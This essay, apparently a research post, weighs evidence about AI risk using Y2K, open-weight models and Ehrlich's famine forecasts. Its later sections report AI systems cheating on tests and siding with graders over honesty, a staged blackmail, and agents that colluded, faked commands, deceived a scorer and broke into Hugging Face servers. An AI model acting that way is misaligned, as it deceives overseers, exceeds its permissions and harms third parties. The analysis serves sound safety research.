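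Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, reported a similar discovery three weeks before the date. *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) describes a survey of the university's systems, from medical laboratories to college kitchens. None of the faults found would have seriously disrupted the university, even if it had ignored them until January. But this conclusion leaves out expensive equipment, such as scanners, whose manufacturers had already supplied corrections. The survey is therefore good evidence that customers had little left to do once their suppliers had acted, but not that the suppliers' work was unnecessary.

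### Failures in what people missed

If the repairs prevented failures, unrepaired copies of the same products should have failed, and some did. Shops that had not installed a free upgrade to their CyberCash payment software charged customers more than once. A small trucking firm in Portland couldn't open its accounts because it had skipped an upgrade. In Kazakhstan, the lifts and air conditioning in some government buildings stopped for the same reason. The Senate committee could not verify every incident on its list, but these comparisons are close to ideal, because customers who had upgraded used the same software and presumably had no such trouble. They suggest the upgrades worked, but also that skipping them usually caused only a nuisance.

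An earlier date fault provides an even clearer comparison. On December 31, 1996, the control software at an aluminium plant couldn't handle the 366th day of a leap year, so the system shut down and equipment was damaged. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its operators heard about the shutdown in time to override the system by hand and avoid the damage. We can be confident that the warning prevented harm at the Tasmanian plant.

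The worst known Y2K failure happened at a hospital in Sheffield. Its software miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave about 150 of them wrong Down's syndrome screening results. According to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, four of the women had babies with the condition, two others decided late to have abortions, and the error went undetected for four months.

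That case counts against "fix on failure", the policy Quiggin recommended for most systems, which meant waiting until something broke and then repairing it. The policy suits a ticket machine that jams, but not a program that keeps running and gives plausible wrong answers. Quiggin made an exception for critical systems, but a hospital would have had to recognise in advance that its screening software was critical.

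There were probably many more failures than we know of, since companies had no reason to publicise them. The Senate committee noticed that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had reported no incidents to the official international centre, although reliable news services had reported some in those countries. Under-reporting does not explain why nothing worse happened, because companies could hide a wrong bill but not a week without electricity.

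### Countries and firms that did little

Anderson had also seen that the larger fear could be tested by comparing countries. British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending hundreds of millions on repairs, while their counterparts in South Korea and the Czech Republic, with similar equipment, were doing nothing. Anderson wrote that "they could not both be right". Either British industry was wasting its money, or several countries were about to be in serious trouble.

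Most people who expected trouble had predicted where it would occur. In 1998 Anderson gave a 60% chance that business failures overseas would cause disruption in Britain. In November 1999 a British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks. But the less prepared countries got through about as well as the others, which even the Senate committee found "somewhat surprising".

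Quiggin's main argument is that those who prepared little also escaped the predicted harm. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem, and small firms everywhere had done little. Poor countries may have been safe because they had few computers, but Italy had plenty. If old software was the danger, countries with older machines should have suffered more.

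Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries had some protection. The price of correcting business software fell from $1 to $2 a line in 1996 to a few cents, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations and the World Bank had helped to set up. Late starters also knew where to look. Koskinen gave the example of lifts, which engineers had tested for about a year before deciding they were generally safe, so nobody who began in 1999 had to repeat that work. Multinational companies fixed their own foreign branches, and many utilities had extra staff ready to run systems by hand.

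The spending figures partly support this reply. Martyn Thomas quotes estimates that in 1999 Italy spent $97 per telephone line, a proxy for the number of computers, and the United States spent $195. So Italy did substantial work that year, about half as much as the United States. But the United States had started years earlier, and its total of $100 billion comes to about $580 for each of its 172 million lines. If Italy did nearly all its work in 1999, it got a similar result for about a sixth of the cost per line.

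By this measure, spending ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria across 50 countries, with no obvious difference in results. The countries with the most to lose spent the most, so this comparison doesn't show that the money had no effect. In the same way, a simple comparison of patients would make a medicine look useless because the sickest take the most of it.

Suppose half of the apparently unprotected systems had hidden protection from somebody else's work. The group's average chance of failure would be 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 60%, or 32.5%, so each quiet system would have a likelihood ratio of 0.675 instead of 0.4. A single quiet system would then be much weaker evidence, but ten would still lower a credence of 50% to 1.9%. Hidden protection may have saved many late starters, but the claim that most neglected systems were heading for serious failure is plausible only if that protection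 reached nearly all of them.

Quiggin also replies to the defenders that if other people's work was so easy to borrow, Australia should have waited and borrowed it too. That seems right for many organisations, but somebody had to write the tools and test the lifts first, and a big bank couldn't have done its repairs in a few months. American federal agencies began coordinated work in 1995 and were still working on it in the middle of 1999.

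### Whether the quiet was predictable

Quiggin argued that people should have expected Y2K to pass without serious failures. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur during 1999, as accounting systems began to handle dates in 2000. There were no reports of critical systems failing that year. Quiggin inferred that the best estimate for critical failures in 2000 was zero, even without further repairs.

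The first part of this argument is strong. If ten critical failures had been on the way, each with a 35% chance of coming in 1999, the chance of seeing none that year would have been 0.65 to the tenth power, or 1.3%. With only two on the way, it would have been 42%. A quiet 1999 was therefore good evidence against many critical failures but poor evidence against one or two. The quiet was also partly the result of repairs already made, and 1999 did not test control systems that reacted only to the current date.

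Quiggin deserves credit for predicting that even the unprepared would be fine. The International Y2K Cooperation Center also claims some credit, because it forecast few serious disruptions, if any, in its reports from September 1999 onwards. By then its staff knew more about the state of the repairs, so this forecast was easier than one made in 1998.

### What is still in dispute

The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Quiggin accepts that a few critical systems needed repair in advance, and Martyn Thomas accepts that people exaggerated the threat, some of them to sell equipment and advice. They can't settle how bad things would have been if large organisations had not repaired their main systems.

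Those systems had no comparison group, since no major bank appears to have risked doing nothing. Koskinen said in January 2000 that without the repairs the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on January 3. He also cited Los Angeles County's estimate that about 60% of its systems would have stopped. Both claims are believable, given what the tests found. But people who had done the repairs were estimating the value of their own work, and by the time Koskinen spoke, nobody could disprove their estimates.

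An organisation could have checked whether its Y2K repairs prevented failures by running an unrepaired copy of its software past midnight on a spare machine and recording what broke. But Quiggin's *Y2K*, written 25 years later, complains that there was almost no serious evaluation and that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

People who worried in 1998 about wrong bills and failed payrolls can reasonably say that the Y2K repairs prevented many of them. That defence is much weaker for predictions of power cuts and food shortages in unprepared countries. The software fault was real, but it probably would not have caused a general breakdown.

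### Open-weight models as the unprotected group

Open-weight models are a rough AI counterpart to Italy because they can be used with fewer precautions. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own hardware. The developers can't see what users do with it, close their accounts or take it back. Many of these models have had some training to refuse dangerous requests, but users can undo it with further training. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private, so they can block requests and ban users. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best private ones, so abilities first sold with safeguards later become available without them.

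Safeguards on a model can explain a quiet outcome only until open-weight models reach similar ability. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards against biological misuse. If open-weight models were nine months behind in the relevant skills, one of similar ability would have been available from about February 2026. Anthropic's safeguards could explain the absence of an attack before then, but afterward a would-be attacker could have used the open model.

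There was still no publicly known attack of this kind by late 2026. How much this should change our minds depends on how dangerous we thought an unguarded model would be. Let the rival view again be that the chance is 1% a year whatever AI does. Over the ten months from February:

| Yearly chance of an attack once an unguarded model is available | Likelihood ratio after ten quiet months | Credence, starting from 50% |
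|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.92 | 48% |
| 60% | 0.47 | 32% |

The absence of an attack is strong evidence against the view that only the companies' safeguards were preventing an early one, but barely any evidence against the view that unguarded models would make a rare event ten times as likely. An attack still needs a willing and competent attacker. In Y2K, the date reached every computer without anyone having to cause it, so the unprotected group showed overnight whether the precautions had been needed.

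OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 lets us compare the nine months when the company held back the full model with the period afterwards. If the delay had been all that prevented a flood of machine-written fake news, the flood should have started once the delay ended, but GPT-2 caused none. The nine months may have given people time to prepare, but anyone defending the delay on those grounds would have to say which preparations made the difference.

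The comparison should be more informative for fraud and cyberattacks because they are common, but victims rarely know which model a criminal used. Companies can also detect misuse on their own services and publish what they find, while nobody can monitor a downloaded model. A count of reported cases could therefore make open-weight models look safer than guarded ones because their misuse is less likely to be detected.

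### Why the comparison is imperfect

The two groups differ in more than their safeguards. An open-weight model may match an older private model on general tests and still be worse at biology, perhaps because its developers left dangerous material out of the training data. Someone worried about the risk can then fairly say that the unprotected models do not yet have the dangerous capability, but they should also say which test result would show that they do.

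The guarded group is not fully guarded either, because users sometimes trick private models into answering forbidden questions. Some protections also cover both groups. Police look for terrorists regardless of which model the terrorists use, and a company that checks orders for synthetic DNA may stop a customer without knowing that AI was involved. These shared defences resemble the Y2K fixes that suppliers sent to every customer. If they are preventing most of the harm, open-weight models will be linked to few harmful incidents even though the danger is real, and the companies' own safeguards will deserve little of the credit.

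Someone planning an attack has good reason to prefer a model that nobody monitors, so open-weight models should attract more than their share of attackers. This makes the lack of recorded harm from these models somewhat stronger evidence against the claim that precautions prevented harm. But the least skilled attackers, who would gain most from AI's help, may also find it hardest to run a large model themselves.

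For misalignment, the comparison is less informative. Some employees fear their companies' strongest models, and nobody outside has models that capable, with or without safeguards. We will see how such models behave without a company's monitoring only when open-weight models catch up, and by then the companies will probably have stronger ones.

There can be no comparison group for human extinction. If Italy's computers had failed, Britain could have learned from it. But if an unguarded AI system killed everyone, no one who had relied on guarded systems would be left to learn from it. We can therefore learn from the open-weight record only about harms that most of the world would survive.

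### What people said the safeguards would prevent

Dario Amodei told the Senate in advance what might happen without safeguards. Open-weight models come closest to having none, so a laboratory trial with novices would test his warning best if it used an open-weight model with its refusals removed. If the model made no difference to the novices' work, Amodei could not attribute the result to Anthropic's precautions.

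But neither the warning nor the reasons Anthropic and OpenAI gave for their safeguards in 2025 included an estimate of how many attacks would follow. Without one, nobody can say how many attacks the safeguards should have prevented, and the companies can't credit the safeguards with the lack of attacks.

Companies could publish how many dangerous requests they block, which would be a little like finding faults before the date. However, blocking a request does not necessarily prevent an attack. Suppose a company blocks 1,000 requests about pathogens, one in a thousand comes from somebody who intends harm, and one in a hundred such people would have succeeded with the model's help. The expected number of attacks prevented is then 0.01. These figures are invented, but a company that wants credit for preventing attacks needs some estimate of the real ones.

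Quiggin noticed that in 1999 an official who recommended Y2K repairs ran almost no risk, because if nothing happened, people would credit the repairs. An official who recommended waiting would save some money if all went well, but take the blame if anything broke. People who design AI safeguards are in a similar position to the first official, while people who want to release models faster have the opposite incentive. Quiggin proposed appointing someone to argue against the consensus and properly evaluating programmes like the Y2K repairs afterwards.

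Both sides could make that evaluation easier by committing to predictions now. Someone who credits the safeguards might predict a 20% chance of a large attack within two years of an open-weight model equalling Claude Opus 4 on agreed tests of biological skill. If no such attack occurs, the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.98, or 0.82, which slightly favours a rival who expects 2%. If an attack occurs and investigators trace it to such a model, the ratio is 10 in favour of the person who predicted 20%. A sceptic who calls the safeguards useless should agree to these ratios in advance and say what result in the trial with novices would change their mind.

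## What present systems show about stronger ones

Safeguards would matter less if the models behind them had harmless aims, and the models people use do behave well most of the time. The aims premise holds that highly capable systems will have goals bad enough for disaster. Because it is about systems stronger than today's, current models' good behaviour counts against it only as far as a weak system's behaviour is evidence of how a strong one would behave.

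### One try

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that we can learn very little about stronger systems from present ones. They describe a gap between the time before AI can overpower humanity, when people can survive a system with bad aims and retrain it, and the time after, when a system that tried to kill everyone would succeed. Engineers can test their methods only on the weaker systems, but the methods "need to work after the gap, on the first try".

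*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes this passage and disputes most of the case built on it. The three founded Mechanize, which works on automating jobs, so they have a stake in AI going ahead. They see no reason to expect such a sharp gap. Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through the same middle stage. During that stage, people can find and correct problems, as they did with cars and planes. Barnett and colleagues think this is already working. They say OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and patched it, without anyone having solved alignment in theory.

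Gradual progress gives people more chances to learn, but there will still be a first system that could win a fight against humans if it tried. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to raising unfriendly dragons, which will roast you once they are grown, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues fairly reply that nobody knows how dragons respond to a slow upbringing, because there are no dragons. But the worry doesn't depend on the analogy. If a system behaves well only because it would lose a fight, it will stop behaving well once it is strong enough to win, and a slow transition won't necessarily reveal this in advance.

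Learning from mistakes works only if the mistakes appear while people can survive them, somebody notices them, and the repair removes the cause instead of hiding it. Cars meet these conditions fairly easily, since brakes don't work better when an inspector is watching. S.K., a commenter on the essay, points out that the fictional company in *AI 2027* also improves its models version by version, but misses one version's bad aims because nobody can read that version's reasoning any more. A scenario can't show that such a failure is likely, but it does show that releasing and patching models doesn't guarantee that bad aims will be caught.

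Yudkowsky and Soares also expect an AI to have bad aims because, they argue, training will leave its motives as unpredictable as evolution left ours. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and it would have been hard to predict from this that people would love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution could adjust only the genome, which contains nothing that a brain learns during its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every number in a neural network. They think this makes training more like bringing up a child, and a child who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

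A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected that developers may be able to adjust every number in a model, but they do it using a few simple scores, chosen largely by trial and error. Developers could be able to change every number and still not know what values to choose. I don't think either analogy can settle this, so we have to look at systems that people have trained.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

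Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also predicts something about systems earlier than superintelligence. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts nothing until superintelligence arrives. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an existing hostile superintelligence as proof.

Kokotajlo replies that no theory is unfalsifiable on its own. Two theories are untestable against each other when they predict the same observations. Suppose a dog is in a burning room, and someone says the fire will grow and kill it. That prediction is testable if everyone else expects the fire to go out. If the others agree that the fire will grow but think the dog will be fine, there is nothing to test until the end. Kokotajlo thinks that people worried about AI did make testable predictions, such as that general-purpose AI was coming and would act as an agent, when most people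 doubted it, and that the doubters then accepted those predictions and complained that the remaining one was unfalsifiable.

This is logically correct, because a likelihood ratio always compares two hypotheses, but it is less useful as a defence of a high estimate. The successful predictions support the capability premise, which many sceptics now accept. If the worried and the sceptical expect the same observations until the catastrophe, then nothing we have seen favours catastrophe, and a high estimate has to rest on theoretical argument alone. Such arguments can be good, but a theorist who has grown more confident over the years should be able to say why. If an observation raised their confidence, the opposite observation would have lowered it, so the theory was testable all along. If they changed their mind by reasoning, as a mathematician does on finding a proof, they should show the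 reasoning.

One catastrophe would refute the sceptics, but no single uneventful year can refute people who worry about AI risk. Kokotajlo answers that each uneventful year still lowers the odds of catastrophe a little.

Yudkowsky has also argued that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. An amateur playing Stockfish, a very strong chess program, can't predict its moves but can safely predict that it will win. Similarly, nobody can predict when an atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is about one in a quintillion.

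Barnett accepts that such cases exist, but thinks we need strong evidence for the endpoint in each one. Physicists know the half-life because they have watched many atoms decay, and Stockfish has a long record of beating people. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence. The chess example also assumes a contest against an AI that is trying to win, which is much of what the argument has to prove.

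A good theory of where AI will end up usually also predicts something about the path there. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the earth should be able to say where it will be in the sky next month, even if she doesn't know its colour. We can fairly ask people who worry about AI for similar predictions, but not for a forecast of every new product.

Another critic argues more specifically that MIRI's old stories made helpful machines sound much harder to build than they turned out to be. In one of Yudkowsky's thought experiments, a person asks a wish-granting device to get their mother out of a burning building, and the device gets her out by blowing up the building. Today's chatbots understand what such a request means. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that they expected a clever machine to understand what people want, and that the difficulty was always in making it care.

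Readers who thought the stories were about machines misunderstanding people should have become less worried when chatbots turned out to understand them. Readers who thought the stories were about machines not caring don't have to become less worried, but they need a way to tell a machine that cares from one that only acts as if it does. Without one, their interpretation is harder to test than the one it replaced.

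### What good and bad behaviour should count for

Yudkowsky and Soares write that a chatbot's claims to be friendly are "just not very much evidence about its internal state", because its developers trained it to make them. They are right about the likelihood ratio, which is close to 1 because that sort of training would produce friendly statements whatever the model's aims were.

Barnett and colleagues reply that we could say the same about anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but we ignore the idea unless we have specific evidence of a plot. We do so because we have long experience of coworkers, and very few of them are poisoners. The cookies aren't evidence of good character, since a poisoner would bring them too. We have no experience of superhuman AI, so the analogy doesn't settle the disagreement about what probability to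 start from.

The same essay makes a better argument. Friendly statements may be weak evidence, but nobody could have taken it for granted that developers would find it fairly easy to make such capable models behave in a friendly way. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not predict this. Suppose someone would have given this outcome a 50% chance if the aims premise is true and an 80% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 0.63, which lowers a 20% credence in the premise to 13.5%.

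They also point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely catch it plotting to kill everyone. If each day of good behaviour had a likelihood ratio of 0.96, a hundred days would divide the odds of the aims premise by about 60, and a few months would nearly rule it out. But the days aren't independent. A model that behaves well today because it is too weak to do otherwise will behave well tomorrow for the same reason, so a hundred such days provide little more evidence than one.

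S.K. adds that no known model could survive without people or take over from them, so a model would gain nothing by trying. This explains why a careful system with terrible aims would do nothing yet, but not why we see no attempts by careless ones. People often attempt hopeless crimes, and AI models make many mistakes. The lack of clumsy attempts is therefore some evidence that few of today's systems have such aims.

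Yudkowsky and Soares treat some AI behaviour as informative. They list six kinds that they think fit their theory, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and chatbots that drove users into delusion. Such failures can reasonably be given more weight than a friendly chat, because developers train hard to prevent them, which makes a failure more surprising than a success.

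But if blackmail raises the estimate, its absence must lower it. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of blackmailing someone in a staged test if the aims premise is true, and a 30% chance if it is false. Someone who starts at 20% should go up to 33% if the model blackmails and down to 12.5% if it doesn't. Someone who would go up to 33% but otherwise stay at 20% violates conservation of expected evidence, because passing the test can be uninformative only if failing it is too.

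Optimists can also make arguments that no evidence could count against. Barnett and colleagues argue that all six kinds of behaviour on the list, including the chatbot Grok's imitation of Hitler, are human rather than alien, so the list supports the opposite conclusion. Yet they also find it reassuring that such behaviour is rare. If both good and bad behaviour count as evidence of safety, their argument has the same fault they find in Yudkowsky and Soares.

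Barnett and colleagues could reply that only alien behaviour would worry them. S.K. offers a possible example, GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, which led it to tell users to post about them on Reddit. Barnett and colleagues would then have to say whether that counts as alien. Human motives in an AI wouldn't obviously be reassuring either, since plenty of people would be dangerous if they had more power than everyone else combined.

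Elsewhere in the essay they take a more defensible position, accepting that flattery and cheating for reward are concerning and plausible future risks but denying that these lead to extinction. On that view, more cheating should raise their estimate of ordinary harm a good deal and their estimate of extinction only slightly.

### Models that learn to please their grader

Developers train many models by having an automated grader score their answers. This makes it hard to judge a model's aims from its behaviour. One model might keep its promises because its developers want it to, and another because it expects a reward from the grader. As long as the grader rewards promise-keeping, the two will behave identically, and we can't tell from good test scores which one we have.

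*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish reward-seeking from other motives. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. If a model cares what its grader rewards, the two copies should behave differently.

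They tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one training run:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed its grader much more closely, even when its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict. A separate set of 14 coding evaluations used harmless matters of style, such as which kind of quotation marks the grader preferred. The tendency to side with the grader over users or developers grew on these too, though more on some than on others. The researchers also tested a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that had learned to cheat for reward in training. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for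 the unmodified version.

This is the kind of prediction about the path that Barnett and colleagues asked for, and it supports those who are worried about AI risk. Training that made the model more capable also made it more inclined to follow something other than its developers' intentions. The result also makes passing a test less reassuring, because a model that follows its grader will often pass. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models recognising an evaluation and choosing the answer they thought it would reward. Models' visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to why they act, so reading it is less reassuring too.

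This result is limited evidence. These versions of o3 had no safety training, so they are not the model OpenAI sold, and the early and late versions come from a single run. The 9% could also reassure someone who trusts developers to build good graders, since the late version nearly always kept its promise when it thought honesty would be rewarded. But a model of this kind has no clear reason to behave well when there is no grader or the grader is easy to fool, and a system able to overpower people would be in that position.

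Højmark and colleagues also doubt that the usual fix, punishing a model for bad behaviour, will work, because the model may learn only what the grader dislikes in that setting. This matters for the case for learning from mistakes, since the fix would stop the behaviour developers had seen without removing its cause.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, some AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI had removed safeguards that normally restrict hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

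*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) presents the findings of an investigation by METR and Redwood Research. One agent concluded that it couldn't solve its exercise honestly and set up a message board in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, used the board to help one another cheat. Within four hours they had found a way to work out the answer to any exercise. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them if it detected their method, so they spent days trying to fool it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the scorer worked.

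An unreleased model was responsible for most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. In more than 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators examined, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. The agents were targeting the scorer, and Greenblatt reports that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* why much of this was unexpected. Cotra had expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately to look for the answers. The publicly known cases of six months earlier mostly involved single agents that edited a test or looked up a solution. Cotra judged that, compared with those cases, the intrusion was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That figure is hard to interpret because nobody has a scale for the distance to a takeover. But the surprise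 is informative, because Cotra already took the risk seriously and still hadn't expected agents to cooperate on this scale.

Some agents risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the others. This behavior is unlikely under the simplest account of what went wrong, in which each model pursues only its own score. People who hold that account should therefore trust it slightly less, even though the incident as a whole seems to support it.

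Others read the events more calmly. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* counts about 17,600 agent actions over four and a half days, denies that these amount to a rogue AI, and separates what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to finish the task. That may well be true, and it is less alarming than a hidden wish for power, but it is consistent with the risk argument, which is that systems with ordinary goals will seek access and resources because these help with nearly anything. Some of the agents did this on a small scale when they joined the attack to get login details and shared computing infrastructure.

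The incident also offers some support for sceptics. These agents pursued an unwanted aim openly and clumsily, long before they had any hope of getting away with it. If many of today's models secretly aimed at taking over, we would expect some of them to be equally clumsy about it. The investigators instead found an enormous effort to cheat on a test.

Cheating for reward is an old problem. Another reader of the essay by Barnett and colleagues cites a 1998 experiment in which a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a target rode in circles, because it earned rewards for moving towards the target and lost nothing for moving away. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore deserve little credit for expecting models to cheat, and Barnett and colleagues had named the same problem eight months before the intrusion. As far as I know, neither side had said how large a case to expect.

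The intrusion counts more heavily against the claim that developers will notice problems and fix them in time. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs, weeks earlier, that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. Greenblatt adds that, by OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Still, everyone survived, OpenAI published a long technical report, and outsiders read the agents' reasoning. This is how developers are supposed to learn from mistakes, though it started late. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outsiders to look only at July 7 to 13, so the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people covers only that week.

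The Hugging Face incident wasn't unique. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. We can't calculate a rate from these cases without knowing how many tasks agents carried out in the same period, and a longer list next year could mean only that more people were looking.

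### Putting the observations together

It helps to write down how likely each observation was under each of the two hypotheses. The percentages here are invented, but anyone who argues from these events relies on estimates of this kind.

| Observation | Chance if the aims premise is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can easily train capable models to be friendly | 50% | 80% | 0.63 | 2.5 |
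| A model blackmails somebody in a staged test | 60% | 30% | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| Further training makes a model side more with its grader | 70% | 40% | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| Agents attack an outside company in order to cheat on a test | 20% | 10% | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| Agents set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company | 15% | 1% | 15 | 0.86 |

Filling in either of the last two columns determines the other, which enforces the rule about expected evidence. The first four things have happened, but the fifth has not, as far as anyone has reported. Multiplying the ratios gives about 3.8, which would raise a 20% probability to 48%.

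That total depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. A sceptic who thought that blackmail, grader-following and the intrusion were each only 1.2 times as likely under the aims premise would move from 20% to 19% on the same events. The multiplication also treats the rows as independent. If the o3 result and the intrusion are two signs of one tendency to please graders, we should count them once, and the worried person gets 32% instead of 48%. I also chose the rows after the events, which makes it easy to reach a preferred answer. It would be better if both sides filled in a table like this for events that haven't happened yet.

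Cotra has come close to doing so. In August 2026 Cotra expected that within six months, by the end of February 2027, AI agents would probably be able to set up the kind of hidden operation in the last row. An uneventful February wouldn't refute this, because it is a claim about ability, and Cotra warned that later groups of agents might cover their tracks better. Evaluators would have to test whether agents could do it. If the agents couldn't, Cotra should lower the estimate and not treat the lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment.

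### Whether the results carry over

Someone who thinks that weak systems tell us little about strong ones should put every ratio in the table close to 1, including those for bad behaviour. We can see this by separating two questions. Let G be the chance that today's models have acceptable aims, and T the chance that whatever is true of their aims will also be true of systems able to overpower us. If it doesn't carry over, let B be the chance that the stronger systems turn out acceptable anyway. Then:

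chance that the stronger systems have acceptable aims = T × G + (1 − T) × B

Suppose B is 30%, and excellent new test results raise G from 90% to 99%. For someone who puts T at 90%, the chance that stronger systems will be acceptable rises from 84% to 92%. For someone who puts T at 10%, it rises from 36% to 37%. If bad results instead lower G from 90% to 60%, the first person's estimate falls by 27 points, to 57%, and the second's by 3 points, to 33%.

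So Yudkowsky and Soares can't consistently put T near zero when chatbots are friendly and near one when Claude blackmails somebody. Barnett and colleagues rely on a high T, so they have to give the Hugging Face intrusion heavy weight. If it had happened before they wrote their essay, they would have found it harder to describe the record from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as steady improvement without qualification.

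We can't determine T by testing a single model. We have to look at how models' aims changed each time their abilities grew, and so far the record is mixed. In everyday use, each generation of models has been more obedient than the last. In training without safety measures, o3 became more focused on satisfying its grader as training continued. In the worst known incidents, what models attempted became much more ambitious within half a year. These trends are compatible, since a model can follow instructions more often and still do more damage when it doesn't.

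The two sides can also make different predictions about a trend before the result is known. OpenAI could repeat the promise-breaking experiment on each new model, this time after safety training, and publish the gap. If safety training works and its effects carry over, the gap should be small and stay small as the models improve. If training mostly teaches models what graders like, the gap should grow. A worried person who thinks there is a 70% chance that it will grow in the next generation, and a sceptic who puts the chance at 40%, would both have to revise their estimates when the result was published.

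## What earlier false alarms and forecasters' records add

Until somebody runs that experiment, many people decide how worried to be by asking who has been right before. Sceptics point to many predicted disasters that never happened, often starting with those predicted by the biologist Paul Ehrlich. People who worry about AI reply that doubters have repeatedly underestimated the technology. Both records are evidence, but they support narrower conclusions than people tend to draw.

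### The population bomb

In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich (1968) argued that poor countries' populations were growing faster than their food supply. These populations were doubling every 20 to 35 years, so the countries would have to double their food supply in that time just to keep hunger from getting worse. Ehrlich saw no sign that their population growth was slowing, as it had in industrial countries. He expected at least ten million people a year to starve to death in the 1970s, most of them children, and far more before the end of the century.

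This is useful as a forecast because it gives a number and a date. It also rules out an obvious excuse, since the deaths would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". But in the revised edition of 1971, three years later, Ehrlich extended the period for the great famines by ten years, from the 1970s to "the 1970s and 1980s".

The predicted population growth happened. There are 2.6 times as many people as in 1961, according to bne IntelliNews' *Global cereal production grows faster than populations, says OWID* (2025), but farmers grow 3.5 times as much cereal, about a third more per person. They do this with very little extra land because, as Our World in Data's *Yields vs. land use* explains, a given area now produces almost three times as much cereal as it did then.

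The famines Ehrlich predicted did not happen. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* covers famines that killed more than 100,000 people, and puts their total from 1970 to 2022 at under 9 million deaths, less than Ehrlich's minimum for a single year. In 1968, a forecaster who projected the average of the previous century, when about 130 million people died in such famines, would have predicted 1.3 million deaths a year. That forecast would also have been too high, but Ehrlich's minimum was nearly eight times that.

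Ehrlich also wrote that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate, but the rate fell. That prediction failed regardless of whether "starve to death" includes people who die from years of poor nutrition, whom famine counts leave out.

Ehrlich's mistake was to project the pressure on food supplies but not how people would respond to it. He did consider programmes to grow more food, but thought they would bring only "a stay of execution". Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) lists the responses that mattered, including higher yields, trade, better health care and emergency relief. Similar weather set off famines in northern China in the 1870s and the 1920s. The first killed 9 to 13 million people and the second half a million, partly because better transport had been built by then and relief could get through. Famines today mostly come from war and abuse of power, which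 keep food from reaching people. They have also become deadlier again in the past few years, so the improvement may not last.

Ehrlich's defenders can't easily credit his book with prompting efforts that prevented the famines, as some people do with alarming books, because he had written that such efforts would fail. His forecast was wrong even if crash programmes did prevent the famines.

Ehrlich himself mostly defended the book by insisting that the crisis was still on its way. This surprised the programmer Dan Luu, who had expected him to say that his warnings had averted it or that the world had been lucky. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* collects some of Ehrlich's later statements. In 1971 Ehrlich had said he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000. He later admitted he would have lost, but added that England was having "all kinds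 of problems, just like everybody else". That replaces a claim that could fail with one that is true of every country. In 2015 he said that if he wrote the book again, his language would be even more apocalyptic.

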